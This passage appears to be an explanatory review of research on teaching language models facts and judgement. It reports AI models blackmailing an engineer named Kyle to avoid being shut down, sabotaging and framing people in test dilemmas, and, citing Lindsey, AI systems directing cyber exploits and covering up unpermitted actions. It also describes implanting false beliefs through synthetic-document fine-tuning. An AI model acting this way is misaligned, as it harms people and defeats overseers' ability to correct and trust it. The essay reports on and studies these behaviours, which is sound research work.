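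The most realistic set had 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects with nonsense names. Its facts were similar to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". On this set, having the articles in the model's input gave a smaller advantage, and fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help with reversals. A model that learns that birds include eagles may also read that eagles have wings, and the connection through wings helps it answer what kind of thing an eagle is. This matters for common sense because its facts are much more densely connected than facts about invented composers. But when the articles gave only a category's parent category, the model drew few of the conclusions that followed, even with the articles in its input.

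The remedy that Lampinen and colleagues propose uses the better method to prepare material for the worse one. Before fine-tuning, a model reads the documents in context and writes down what follows from them, either one sentence at a time or by connecting one document with all the others. The developer adds these inferences to the training data. For the violet light, the additions might include:

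- If a street is closed for a parade, there is a violet light above the signal before it.
- A driver who sees a violet light should look for a route that avoids the parade.
- Waiting at a violet light will not help until the parade is over.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged set brought the score on reversals of the celebrity facts close to the in-context score, and on several other tests it did better than having the documents in context. The inferences added no outside information, since the original documents already implied them, but a model trained on a conclusion no longer has to reach it when answering a question.

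Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences, each its own training example, also improved the results, probably because a model learns little from repetition within a document. If an article has just stated that violet means a parade, the model may give the next restatement a probability of 0.99. The loss is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the weights barely change. As a separate example, the restatement would be harder to predict, so the loss would be higher and the weights would change more.

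A preliminary experiment with procedural rules gave a similar result. Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on mathematical expressions, loosely like finding a derivative, and taught it through examples. With few examples, placing them in the model's context worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples hardly helped in context but kept improving the results of fine-tuning.

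All the main results come from one old model, and on some tests a smaller version of it did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. Nonsense names also made it harder for the model to use a long input. The advantage of context therefore depends on how well a model uses the text in its input.

### Thousands of documents about one belief

Another way to teach a model a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning. A second language model writes thousands of texts that presuppose the fact, and the developer trains the first model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. For the violet light, these might include a page from a driving handbook, a news story about drivers who ignored the light, a supplier's catalogue and a forum post by someone who missed a dentist's appointment.

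Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply a model believes a fact after such training. They judged this by the extent to which the model uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement. They used mostly false facts, because a false one shows clearly whether an answer came from the training or from the model's earlier knowledge. Their standard example is that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F.

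For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A language model used these to write 40,000 documents, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they had a model write 20 persuasive prompts that stated the fact and used the best of them. They also tried model editing, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another.

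To test whether models would use the fact, the researchers gave them tasks that involved it without asking about it. For the cake, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models that had trained on the documents usually used the false temperature, as did models that had it in their prompt. Model editing mostly failed. Training on varied documents carried over to new tasks much better than training on paraphrases of the same few paragraphs.

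This is some evidence of unprompted use, since nobody asked the model for a baking temperature. However, a recipe has to include a temperature, so the task itself calls for the fact, whereas a driver can respond to a red light without having to state any fact.

The methods differed most when the researchers challenged the false claim. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four rounds. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often stopped asserting it. Models that had trained on the documents mostly kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. One model mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice but still answered 450°F.

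Training was less effective at teaching claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal numbers. An ordinary probe classified most of the false facts as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and facts the model already had, caught most of the falsehoods. It missed those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. These results don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods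 the probe caught, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have detected that instead.

Like the facts that took hold well, the violet light is new and contradicts nothing basic. Most lessons in common sense would be even easier in this respect, since they agree with what a model learned in pretraining. But a line in the prompt did about as well as 40,000 documents when nobody argued with it, so training on documents is worthwhile mainly for beliefs that have to withstand argument or apply to every task.

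*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the benefits of prompting and training on documents. The researchers trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, always putting the relevant fact in a marked place in the input so the model could learn to treat whatever appeared there as true. The model was better at accepting new facts than an ordinary model with a prompt. But when someone pushed back over several turns, it gave way more easily than models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

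### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Anthropic's developers have tried to teach AI models something closer to general good sense than a single fact, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with a set of fictional dilemmas in which some AI models behaved badly. In one, a model that handles a company's email reads that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

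These models did not lack knowledge. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead because it judged that its assigned goal mattered more. The earlier evidence from the UK AI Security Institute did not show whether a model that acts against its own judgement has failed to make the judgement or has given it too little weight. In this example, the model made the judgement but gave it too little weight.

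Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training text | Approximate amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasons for the good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 3% |
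| The same, with reasons, and more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right choice, in situations nearly identical to the test, made surprisingly little difference, but adding the reasons for those choices made a large one. In the most efficient training set, a user described an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting round a rule, and the model gave thoughtful advice without facing the temptation itself. The equivalent for the violet light would be to train a model to advise drivers about blocked streets in general and then let it drive.

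The quality of the advice mattered more than the topic. In the last step of preparing this set, a model rewrote each answer to better match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

Training on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment with situations unlike the dilemmas, a kind of score that training on cases like the test did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A good test score after such training can therefore be misleading, as could WROP's high ratings on scenes from its own training programs.

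Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic documents, some discussing the constitution and others telling stories about AIs that behave admirably. They suspected that the model had learned how AIs act from science fiction and fell back on this when its later training didn't cover a situation. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. On tests of what the constitution contains, training on documents worked better than training on the same content as questions and answers.

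These results fit the studies with people. Fong and colleagues found that a rule and worked examples each helped and that their effects added up, and Kutasov and colleagues also recommend combining principles with demonstrations. But Kutasov's team doesn't fully understand why its methods work. The stories may have helped because they show good reasoning, or just because they show kind AIs. Anthropic also used its own tests, and after training, a model still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself.

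*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from another Anthropic team published on 3 December, is much less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

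The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to a few kinds of test, though the training they tried first did not. Anthropic has used the better methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they have not been enough to prevent misconduct in newer models. Training on advice did carry over to blackmail tests, but both were written as ethical problems. An agent in the middle of a long technical task has fewer cues that an ethical question has come up.

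### Whether a finished network can go on learning

A learner may become harder to teach over time, as adults find it harder than children to learn a new accent. Neural networks can have this problem too, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because the network becomes less able to learn new things.

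The researchers used labelled photographs from 1,000 categories to make a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats from houses, and the same network learned one task after another. Since the tasks were equally difficult, its scores would stay level if it kept its ability to learn. The scores sometimes rose at first and then fell. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

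In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five categories of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its earlier learning helped up to 40 categories, where it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but with 100 categories it did five percentage points worse. A simulated ant learning to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about three million steps, but by 20 million it was failing every attempt, even though its environment had not changed.

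In these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input and others had become redundant, leaving less variety for new learning to build on. Prakash, He and colleagues describe an early sign in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a 2026 conference paper. Just as a new task starts, the loss stops curving in most directions, so small changes to the weights no longer help the network learn.

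Dohare and colleagues tested several remedies. One of them, L2 regularisation, pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step:

w ← w − η · (∂L/∂w + λw)

Here λ is a small number that sets the strength of the pull. Shrink and Perturb adds small random changes to this pull. The best method was the researchers' own, continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. A network using it kept learning for as long as they tested it. Several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

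Much of this may not apply to teaching a finished language model. Dohare and colleagues did not test one because a systematic study would have been too expensive. Their networks also learned thousands of unrelated tasks in a row, whereas a developer usually does only a few rounds of fine-tuning. The large models in the studies above learned new facts easily, and Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents works better as models get bigger. The limit matters more for agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Silver and Sutton want such agents, and Sutton also worked on the plasticity study.

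Forgetting is the more immediate risk. A network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so a change that lowers the loss on new text can damage what the network learned before. The change can also make the network apply the new lesson too broadly. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents alone, the models brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. A model trained on 40,000 documents about violet lights might mention parades when asked about a red light.

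The usual remedy is to keep some of the old material in the training:

L = L(new text) + L(old text)

A change to the weights that helped with violet lights but made the model worse at ordinary text would then raise the second part of the loss, so training would counteract it. For this reason, Slocum and colleagues added as many web pages as synthetic documents. They also started each synthetic document with a marker, which the model did not have to predict, so that the model could associate the unusual frequency of parades with the marker. For very large amounts of new data, according to Dohare and colleagues, developers have mostly discarded the old network and trained a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars.

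Later training can erase a lesson, just as the lesson can erase earlier knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by training models on documents about the constitution and then giving them a round of reinforcement learning. The models kept their advantage over a model that had not seen the documents, and their behaviour continued to improve. However, this round also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the lesson. Months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where models are rewarded for finishing, would be a harder test.
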